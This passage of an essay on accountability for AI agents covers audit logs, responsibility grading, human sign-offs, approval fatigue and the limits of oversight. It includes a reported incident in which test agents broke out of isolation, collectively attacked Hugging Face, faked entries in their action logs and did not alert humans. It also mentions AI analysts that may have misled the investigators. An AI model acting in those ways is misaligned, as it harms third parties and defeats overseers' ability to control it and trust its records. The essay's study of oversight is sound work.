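A log can have four of these properties and lack the fifth. Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the foundation, because an auditor can't rely on anything in a record that somebody may have altered. They grade integrity from 0 to 3. Level 0 offers no protection, level 1 prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures that outsiders can check without relying on the company's own system.

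Policy checkability depends on which fields a log records. An auditor who checks a rule against a log may find that the action complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. If a rule π depends on a field that is missing from every relevant step in the log L, then π(L) = ⊥, where ⊥ means "undecidable". Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, but it means that one missing field can make every rule that depends on it uncheckable, however many events the log contains.

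Suppose the company requires the clerk to open the supplier's previous invoice before approving a new one. The log records every approval to the second but not which documents the clerk opened, so nobody can tell from it whether the clerk followed the rule for the 48,000-euro invoice or any of the other 59 that day. Even if the company kept the logs for ten years, it couldn't check this without adding a field for opened documents.

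The new field would still not show whether the clerk compared the account numbers after opening the document. Nian and colleagues limit their result to rules that a machine can check, such as whether an approval came before a payment. They leave open how far auditors could check rules that depend on meaning. A rule such as "The clerk must consider whether the invoice is genuine" is presumably one of the hardest to check, because much of the considering happens in the clerk's head.

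### Checking people's answers against the log

A well-designed log can still make it much easier to check a clerk's explanations, which helps answerability. If the clerk says that the screen didn't show the old account number, the manager can check this against a log of what the screen displayed. A clerk who claims to have rung the supplier can point to a record of the call. If approvals require a personal signing key, a clerk who denies having approved the invoice has a better chance of showing that they didn't.

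In each case, the manager can use the log to check a factual claim in the clerk's answer, but must still judge whether a phone call was a good enough reason to accept a new account number. Without the log, the clerk might have a good answer but no way to convince anyone it was true, so logging can protect overseers as well as expose their failures.

Nian and colleagues' central claim is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". Their sense of accountability concerns what an auditor can determine, so the claim is nearly true by definition. But it is too strong as a claim about who may be blamed. If the clerk confesses to taking a bribe from the fraudster, others can fairly blame the clerk even if the company kept no log. The manager can likewise defend or apologise for the quota without knowing what the agent did on a particular morning.

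### What the measurements show

Nian and colleagues used a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects to assess how far current agents are from being auditable. The scan found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64 percent involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. They argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan did not measure logging, and a project could have an insecure tool and still keep a good log.

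The software in the study intercepts each of an agent's tool calls, checks it against a set of rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. If the invoice agent made ten calls for each of its 600 payments, the delay would total about 50 seconds a day. The software also blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls.

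So the company could hardly object that keeping good records would slow the agent down. Storage and privacy may be better objections, since detailed logs contain a lot of information about suppliers and staff. The test also showed that the records captured the program that made each call more reliably than the chain of people and agents behind it.

Companies sometimes have no log to consult, for example when someone has pasted an agent's output into an email. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text to the right agent. When every agent identifier was removed, that share fell to between 21 and 25 percent, compared with at most about 4 percent for the alternatives.

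Nian and colleagues built all these tools themselves, and they acknowledge that they have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

### Putting a number on causal responsibility

Suppose the invoice log has all five properties, and the company wants to know how much each participant contributed to the loss. *AUDITA* proposes a way to calculate this. Every participant, human or AI, signs each message, cites the earlier messages it acts on and states the message's intended effect. After something goes wrong, the system discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It grades the rest by estimating what would have happened without them, then reruns the recorded events with each supposed cause removed to confirm that the outcome changes.

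The grade is 1/(|X\*| + |W\*|), where the vertical bars mean the number of items in each set. X\* is a smallest set of messages or omissions that would have prevented the outcome if they had been different. W\* contains any other facts that have to stay as they actually were for that change to make a difference. A participant who belongs to several such sets receives the highest of the resulting grades.

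| How the payment came about | X\* | W\* | Clerk's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needed the agent's order and the clerk's approval | The clerk's approval | Nothing | 1/(1 + 0) = 1 |
| Either of two clerks could approve it alone, and both did | Both approvals | Nothing | 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2 |
| The clerk approved it, but a deputy would have done so if the clerk had refused | The clerk's approval | The deputy did not approve it | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |

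In the first row the agent's order also gets a 1, because the payment would not have happened without it. The grades add up to 2, so they are not shares of the blame, and the company can't use them to divide the 48,000 euros. With two clerks, changing one approval makes no difference because the other is enough, so X\* has to include both. This seems better than picking one clerk arbitrarily or concluding that neither mattered.

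But the grades don't show whether anyone had a good reason. In the first row, a clerk who called the supplier on a number the fraudster had tampered with gets a 1, and so does a clerk who clicked without reading. If the company adds a second clerk who also approves the invoice without looking, the first clerk's grade falls from 1 to 1/2, even though the first clerk's check and reasons for approving haven't changed.

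*AUDITA* partly allows for this by separating causal involvement from culpability. Its system finds a participant culpable only if they broke a duty on a list registered in advance and the breach made a difference to the outcome. This protects participants who follow the rules, even when others conspire to make them a cause of the harm. But it makes the finding depend on whoever wrote the list. If the registered duty is to decide on each invoice within nine seconds, the clerk who clicked without reading has complied, while a clerk who took a minute to check the bank details would be in breach.

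The manager who set the quota may not appear in the analysis, because *AUDITA* assumes that participants influence each other only through recorded messages, and the manager may have announced the quota at a staff meeting. Rerunning the events also has limits, because a company can rerun software with fixed settings but can't rerun the clerk's decision. The company can easily work out that the payment would have failed without the clerk's approval. But it has to judge whether the clerk would have rejected the invoice if the agent had highlighted the new account number, and the answer could determine whether the clerk has a good excuse.

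### Finding the decisive mistake

Many companies would simply ask a language model to read the log and identify what went wrong. The Who&When benchmark tested this in 2025 on failures by teams of agents. According to *AUDITA*, the best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 percent.

Newer models probably do better. *AUDITA* reports that its own system made about a third as many errors in assigning responsibility as a language-model judge when teams of agents solved school mathematics problems. On incidents modelled on real robot accidents, it exactly recovered the responsibility that the researchers had planted. These tests differ from Who&When, so they don't show how far scores on it have risen. They also relied on signed messages and exact reruns, which few companies have.

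Some of the robot incidents were accidents for which nobody was responsible. *AUDITA*'s system blamed nobody for these, but the language-model judges always named someone. This should worry a company that plans to ask a model whose fault the payment was. If the question is worded as though somebody was at fault, the model could easily pick the clerk, whose name is in the log.

### Whether an agent's written reasoning supplies reasons

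Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can record it. The invoice agent might have written, "Known supplier, usual amount, payment due, so submit." This looks like the kind of reason the rest of the log lacks.

The agent's written reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what led to the action. The company could test this by giving the agent the same invoice under a different supplier's name. If the decision changes but the written reasoning never mentions the supplier, the reasoning has left out something that affected the decision. One such test can't establish whether the reasoning was faithful on the day of the fraud, and neither can the log, which only stores what the agent wrote.

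Even when an agent's stated reasoning is faithful, it may explain a payment without justifying it. The agent's note shows that it relied on the supplier's name and the amount, and apparently ignored the account number. This helps whoever has to repair the agent, and helps the manager explain the payment to the supplier. But the company still needs the clerk's reasons for approving the invoice and the manager's reasons for trusting an agent that didn't compare account numbers.

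### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case shows how much investigators can learn from logs and written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the records. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

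The researchers reconstructed the order of events, identified the agents that coordinated the work and inferred a good deal about motives. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in how the test was scored, but the researchers didn't have time to check the labels carefully. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One of them added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None of them tried to alert a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it.

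A note like that from a human employee would be close to a confession. There is some reason to take the agents' reasoning at face value, because they readily tampered with the records of their actions but did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. METR's researchers weren't sure why, but they mention one possible reason, which is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, so the agents may not have learned to write it with a reader in mind. Trusting the agents' reasoning might be a mistake if a company had rewarded them for writing reasons that sounded good.

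The records of actions were less reliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained false entries that the agents had created. One showed a test command that never ran. The false entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A hash chain alone would not have exposed the false entries, because they were already false when recorded. The transcripts also had gaps. METR estimated that they covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

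Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the researchers relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One analysis did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the researchers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that people may struggle to verify oversight when developers use AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

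Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR investigated seven questions about the agents, including what they did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The findings therefore explain in some detail why agents joined the attack, but not why OpenAI considered the test environment safe enough to use.

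### California's demand for an answer

By the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and served an investigative subpoena on the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In Hohfeld's terms, a subpoena is the use of a power. METR had no such power and depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, though METR disclosed where this affected anything important.

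Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI organisations and allows for up to 100 further defendants, but names no individual employee, which in Bovens's scheme treats the company as a single actor. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

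Very little of this depends on which of the 700 agents did what. Even if the state accepted every detail of METR's reconstruction, it would still have to prove what people at OpenAI knew and decided before the test began. Emails, risk assessments and minutes of meetings would probably be more useful for that than more transcripts. The agents' logs could still matter if the warning signs were in records that OpenAI already held, because the state could then ask who was supposed to read them.

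The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has already answered. According to the complaint, the company responded to subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and had published detailed technical and independent reports. Both accounts could be largely true, because a company can publish a lot about what its agents did while disclosing little about its own decisions.

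Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct in question. Unlike METR, the court can impose consequences, so it is a forum in Bovens's sense.

OpenAI's spokesperson also said that the lawsuit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This might partly excuse OpenAI's failure to predict exactly what its agents would do. But if the labs had identified the challenge before July, OpenAI presumably knew about it too, and California can ask why the company went ahead with the test.

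## What a human signature or approval establishes

The only entry a human made in the invoice agent's log is the clerk's approval. At best, that entry shows who released the 48,000 euros. Companies usually want a sign-off to establish also that someone will take the consequences if the payment turns out badly, and that a person looked at the invoice before the money went out.

An ordinary signature can establish attributability, answerability or accountability without the other two. Someone who signs for a neighbour's parcel shows who took it in but doesn't vouch for its contents. Someone who guarantees a friend's business loan agrees to pay if the friend can't, even if they have never seen the accounts. A vet who signs a horse's health certificate tells the buyer that they have examined the horse, and if it turns out to be lame, the buyer can ask what the examination involved.

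| What the signer does | Everyday example | In the invoice case | Closest notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies themselves | Signing for a parcel | The clerk shows who approved the payment | Causal attribution |
| Accepts the consequences | Guaranteeing a loan | The clerk agrees to lose a bonus if the invoice is false | Accountability, but only the sanction and not the blame |
| Certifies an inquiry | Signing a health certificate | The clerk vouches for having checked the invoice and having reasons to think it genuine | Answerability |

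The click identifies the clerk. The label "Approve" doesn't show whether the clerk also accepted the consequences or certified that a check was done. That depends on what the company told its staff approval means.

If the button were more specific and read "I have compared the bank details with this supplier's last invoice", the company could ask the clerk whether they had done so. A clerk who pressed it without comparing them would have made a false statement, even if the invoice was genuine. But with nine seconds per invoice, the clerk would have to choose between making false statements and missing the quota.

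### Accepting blame in advance

A signature can create a duty to pay, since a guarantor owes the bank nothing before signing. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, argue that an agreement can create moral responsibility too.

The starting point is Robert Sparrow's argument about military robots that choose their own goals. If such a robot kills surrendering soldiers, punishing it achieves nothing because it can't suffer, and blaming a programmer or commander is unfair because neither controlled its choice. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for such acts, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use these robots.

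Champagne and Tonkens think Sparrow overlooked that, before the army deploys the robots, a general or president could accept the blame, and any praise, for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility and would make accepting it a condition of holding the post. Their comparisons include a patient, who takes on some responsibility for the risks of an operation by consenting to it, and a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the officers' actions even when the captain had no causal role in them.

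They admit that the proposal, like scapegoating, attaches blame to a person without a causal link. But unlike a scapegoat, the commander agrees freely, knows the terms and gets the prestige of high office in return. They also expect the arrangement to make commanders careful, and they think the army shouldn't deploy the robots if nobody is willing to sign.

Champagne later argued that a tourist doesn't become a spy even if a billion people blame them for spying. This is consistent with his earlier view only if the commander's consent can establish something that other people's accusations can't.

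Kiener argued in 2022 that agreeing to be blamed doesn't make blame fair. Suppose a commander agrees to take the blame for what robots do. If the commander tested the robots thoroughly, had good reason to trust them and made no mistakes, there is no fault to blame the commander for. The agreement doesn't change that, just as people don't become fitting objects of hatred by declaring that they deserve it. If the commander skipped the tests, blame is fair, but it would have been equally fair without the agreement.

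Champagne and Tonkens might instead defend only legal punishment, since criminal law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault. Kiener replies that such offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, unlike a massacre. Agreeing beforehand might make the burden fairer, but a commander who agrees once, on taking the post, can't foresee what the robots will do. Letting commanders decide more freely whether to accept the burden would be fairer, but some would decline, leaving nobody responsible in those cases.

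Kiener's objection seems right about blame. The comparison with patients also gives Champagne and Tonkens less support than they need. A patient who consents to an operation may lose the right to complain about certain risks, but we don't think the patient is to blame if one of them happens. Champagne and Tonkens's point about incentives still holds, because a commander who expects punishment has a reason to test the robots whether or not the punishment would be deserved, but this incentive helps only if testing can reveal the fault.

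### Taking on a duty to answer

Kiener thinks people can choose to take on answerability, but not blame. Someone who helped develop or use an AI system can declare that they will answer for a harm it caused. They then owe the victims an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent a repeat. Unlike the commander's blank cheque, this declaration can also come after the harm.

Kiener's model is the act of making a promise. On a view Kiener takes from the philosopher David Owens, promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. If you promise to help a friend move house, the friend can insist on it or let you off. Kiener thinks victims have a similar interest in being owed an explanation. A company that explains an accident purely as a courtesy doesn't satisfy this interest, because the victim has no right to insist on the explanation.

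Not everyone can take responsibility for an outcome. A stranger who claims responsibility for an accident may insult the victims or distract them from the people who should answer for it. Kiener holds that taking responsibility is most valuable when the person was close to the outcome and contributed a lot to it.

Kiener argues that the declaration isn't redundant even when the victims badly need an explanation, because wanting someone to have a duty doesn't give them one. Your neighbour may want you to be obliged to paint their house, but that doesn't oblige you. Even where a duty to explain already exists, a declaration can make it more definite, and when dozens of people worked on a system, it gives the victims a particular person to ask.

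This is answerability in a broader sense than Smith's, because what the person answers for need not reflect their own judgment. It is also optional, so it may leave gaps. Kiener suggests organisations could make it a condition of certain jobs, which would be a form of strict moral answerability.

Signing could therefore give the clerk a duty to explain the payment to the unpaid supplier, but the clerk would still have little to say. The manager's signature would be more useful to the supplier, because the manager contributed more to the failure and knows why the quota was so tight.

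### How people approve agents' requests

Most of the evidence on whether people examine what they approve comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. Users could approve requests this often without being careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, but they may do so because they prefer another approach rather than because they spotted a danger.

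In a more informative experiment, commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced the text of one permission request per tester with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers caught six that the check had missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 percent.

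The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most approvals with the automated check. But the decline over a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" gradually stop paying attention.

People did better in a shorter test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent was meant to do. Those who reviewed actions one by one approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40 percent. They may have done better partly because they had much less time to get tired.

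Many developers admit that they don't look closely at what they approve. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64 percent of whom said they often approve at least one type of action without close review.

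Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving an agent's actions. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 percent still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. Wu and colleagues also found that approving without close review was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70 percent) than among those who didn't (43 percent). Developers who compare the old and new code line by line were more careful about several kinds of action, including destructive commands, perhaps because the comparison gives them something concrete to check.

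Even a careful reader may not learn much from an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that these requests show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Like Anscombe's man at the pump, a developer who approves it and loses a week's work can give reasons for running a setup script but not for deleting the files.

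So this kind of approval reliably identifies the developer but often certifies nothing. It could certify more if the request showed which files would change, came rarely enough for someone to read it, and left time to refuse. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for many users, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the figures hold up in real use, this should prevent more harm than approving requests out of habit. Little answerability is lost, because someone still chose to rely on the check and can be asked why.

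### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

A signature can do more damage when people outside the company rely on it. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill in a letter signed by one of its medical directors, which said the test was not "medically necessary". *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that the same director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

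According to internal documents that Rucker and colleagues obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months using a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of the doctors' time in total. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said.

Cigna disputes this account. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), it said that PxDx is a simple process for common, low-cost tests and treatments, that it uses no AI or algorithm, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim. Although PxDx certainly isn't an AI agent, the case matters here because Cigna's health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and patients sued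 over whether a click met that requirement.

Cigna argued that it did, because doctors controlled the process. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading of the plans. According to Hilton, he wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain language. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) decided only which claims could continue, not whether Cigna had done what the patients alleged.

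According to Cigna's answer to the complaint (2025), the judge dismissed one type of claim for all the plaintiffs and two others for three of them. Cigna had submitted evidence that PxDx hadn't handled those three patients' insurance claims. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that other plaintiffs' claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition went ahead because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care.

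In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the two sides in the lawsuit said that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

If the patients' account is right, the signature did not establish answerability, because the doctor had no file to consult and therefore no reasons about the particular patient. The people at Cigna who wrote the general rule may still have had good reasons for it, since it could be sensible not to pay for a certain test when the patient has a certain diagnosis. But then an honest letter would explain the rule and name whoever is responsible for it. A doctor's signature under "not medically necessary"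 leads the patient to believe that a doctor considered the case.

### Lawyers who sign for invented cases

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal and factual claims have proper support, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A judge who suspects that the lawyer made no such inquiry can order the lawyer to explain and can impose a sanction.

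In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and it generated several fake court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing that cited them without reading any of the cases. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, Judge Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and the lawyers submitted fake text that ChatGPT had also generated. Castel imposed a 5,000-dollar penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He noted that things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

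LoDuca's signature made the failure to check the cases LoDuca's own, under a rule already in force when LoDuca signed. It didn't show that anyone had checked them, and nobody had. LoDuca had trusted a colleague of many years, but the rule puts the duty to inquire on the person who signs. The judge didn't need to decide whether anyone could have predicted that ChatGPT would invent a case, and LoDuca didn't have to answer for how ChatGPT works.

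This is fair largely because lawyers can make the inquiry. A lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes and leave it out if it doesn't exist. A medical director without the patient's file can't make a similar check, and neither can a clerk who can't see the supplier's old account number. If the invoice company adopted the lawyers' rule without changing the clerk's screen or quota, the clerk would sign false certificates and be easy to punish when something went wrong.

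Even lawyers, who face the threat of sanctions, have since submitted invented citations in hundreds of cases. A rule like this does more to make someone explain a bad filing than to prevent one.

### Approving fewer decisions over time

An organisation might also want human approval only until a system has proved reliable. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system prescribe acne creams from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

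At first, the physician can answer for each prescription, provided they see the patient's details and have time to consider them. A later review can still catch a mistake and give the physician reasons for leaving a prescription in place, but the review can't be why the patient received it. Once the clinic moves to sampling, no doctor may have considered a particular patient. A doctor can then defend only the process, such as the short list of treatments and the size of the sample.

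The early approvals also provide evidence for relaxing the later ones, but 100 patients are too few to reliably reveal a rare mistake. If the system makes a certain mistake with one patient in 200, the chance that it won't happen among the first 100 is 0.995^100, or about 61 percent. Among the first 500, the chance falls to about 8 percent. The reviews up to the 500th patient are therefore important, assuming that the reviewers can recognise the mistake.

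According to the patients, Cigna's letters carried a doctor's signature even though no doctor had judged their cases individually. The clinic can avoid this by not presenting an unreviewed prescription as a doctor's decision. If a patient whose prescription wasn't in the weekly sample reacts badly to a cream, no doctor can tell that patient why they approved it, because none did. The patient can still ask for an explanation from whoever decided that reviewing a sample was enough, and a good answer would have to include what the reviewers found in the first 500 cases.

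## What the power to monitor and intervene establishes

Once the clinic stops reviewing every prescription, it could still have a doctor watch the prescriptions on a screen and stop any that look wrong. The doctor signs nothing, but if a bad prescription goes out while the doctor is watching, it seems fair to ask why the doctor let it through.

A driving instructor with a second brake pedal is in a similar position. The learner steers, but the instructor can see the road and stop the car. If the learner pulls out in front of a lorry and the instructor does nothing, others can ask, "Why didn't you brake?" The instructor knew what was happening and had control through the pedal, so letting the car go on was the instructor's own judgment, and the instructor has to answer for it.

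Applied to agents, the argument assumes that the overseer understands what the agent is doing, that the overseer can change the outcome, and that an overseer who does nothing has judged that the agent should go on. Suppose the invoice company replaces the sign-offs with monitoring. The clerk now watches all 600 payments on a screen and can stop any of them before the bank sends it. Over an eight-hour day, a new payment appears every 48 seconds. All three assumptions are open to doubt in this case.

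### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and propose four conditions a person must meet to do that. The last column of the table applies these conditions to the clerk.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the clerk could lack it |
|---|---|---|
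| Causal power | An available action that would make a relevant difference | The stop button works only after the money has gone |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | The screen doesn't show the supplier's old account number |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it out | The work is so dull that the clerk can't keep paying attention |
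| Fitting intentions | The will to do the job properly | The clerk is working with the fraudster |

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) are enough for moral responsibility. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. They give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person meets the first three conditions and so is fully responsible, but is a terrible overseer.

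If this is right, even people who see oversight purely as a safety measure can't ignore responsibility. A company that makes its clerk effective at preventing fraud also makes the clerk morally responsible for preventing it. But the account applies only to the overseer, not the whole arrangement. The company could also reduce fraud by improving the agent, even if the clerk contributed nothing and had nothing to answer for.

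A "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button, only seems to let a person influence the system, so it does not give them causal power. An unattractive option is still a real one. If the clerk can stop a suspicious payment only by halting all 600, the clerk has causal power, and others can assess a reason such as "I didn't want to stop everything over one odd invoice". A clerk who has only a pseudo-option risks becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

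Sterz and colleagues also point out that expecting to explain their decisions may make overseers more attentive, but that overseers who must file a report whenever they override the system may leave errors alone to avoid defending the override. Such a rule also doesn't require overseers to give reasons for letting the agent continue, which is what the clerk does nearly every 48 seconds.

### Automation bias and lapses of attention

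Automation bias, or relying too much on a system's output, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem that the system didn't flag.

Even experts are prone to automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The rate of automation bias, counted as cases in which an expert was right alone but wrong after bad advice, was about 7 percent. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. The experts still did better overall with the AI system than without it, so the result gives little reason to remove the system.

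Some groups may be less prone to automation bias than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a rate of 3.9 percent among cadets at West Point, the US military academy, compared with 9.0 percent among the general public. Training might explain the difference, but so might how the academy selects its cadets. Effort also seems to matter. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

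Because most of the 600 payments are genuine, the clerk at the screen is also likely to become worse at spotting the exceptions the longer they watch. Psychologists call this effect "vigilance decrement". Railways have tried to keep drivers alert by making them press pedals or buttons to show they are awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), early studies found that drivers can learn to press them out of habit, even when they are no longer properly aware of the situation. Making the clerk click every ten minutes to confirm that they were watching could fail in the same way.

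Monitoring may also make people worse at oversight over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems erodes the skills that oversight requires. For example, a clerk who has stopped checking invoices may forget what a false one looks like. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing.

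### Checking without finding the error

People who actively check an agent's work can still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained an error that the required tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

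In one task, the code was supposed to calculate what a customer owed, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 cases with a hidden error and a usable result.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
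| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways, bringing the total to 28. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One participant said of the test cases and the required tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". This is a poor reason, given the warning, but it is still a reason, because the participant judged that passing the tests was enough and others can ask for a defence of that judgment. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving final approval to the user is not enough for meaningful human responsibility. That seems too strong if responsibility includes answerability, because people can be answerable for checking badly.

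Now suppose the clerk's attention drifts after four hours at the screen, and the fraudulent payment goes through. The clerk has made no judgment about that payment, and could answer "Why did you let it through?" only by explaining how attention works. The third premise fails because doing nothing expresses a judgment about a payment only if the person was attending to it. If almost anyone would have lapsed by then, it is better to ask why the manager expected a person to watch 600 payments a day.

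There is some evidence that overseers can do better. Participants in the programming study fixed 28 percent of the hidden errors in the first half and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed, though practice may also have helped. Obvious failures seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 errors involved only six people, so this result is tentative.

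*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems in which people and agents working together did better than agents alone. The evidence on both sides is limited because most empirical work on oversight uses artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026).

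### Feeling responsible for a drone crash

If people choose badly under pressure, a company might let software remove the bad choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. Each of 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying by itself. Towards the end of each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery. Participants then had up to seven seconds to choose from six actions, such as landing or flying higher, or to reject them all.

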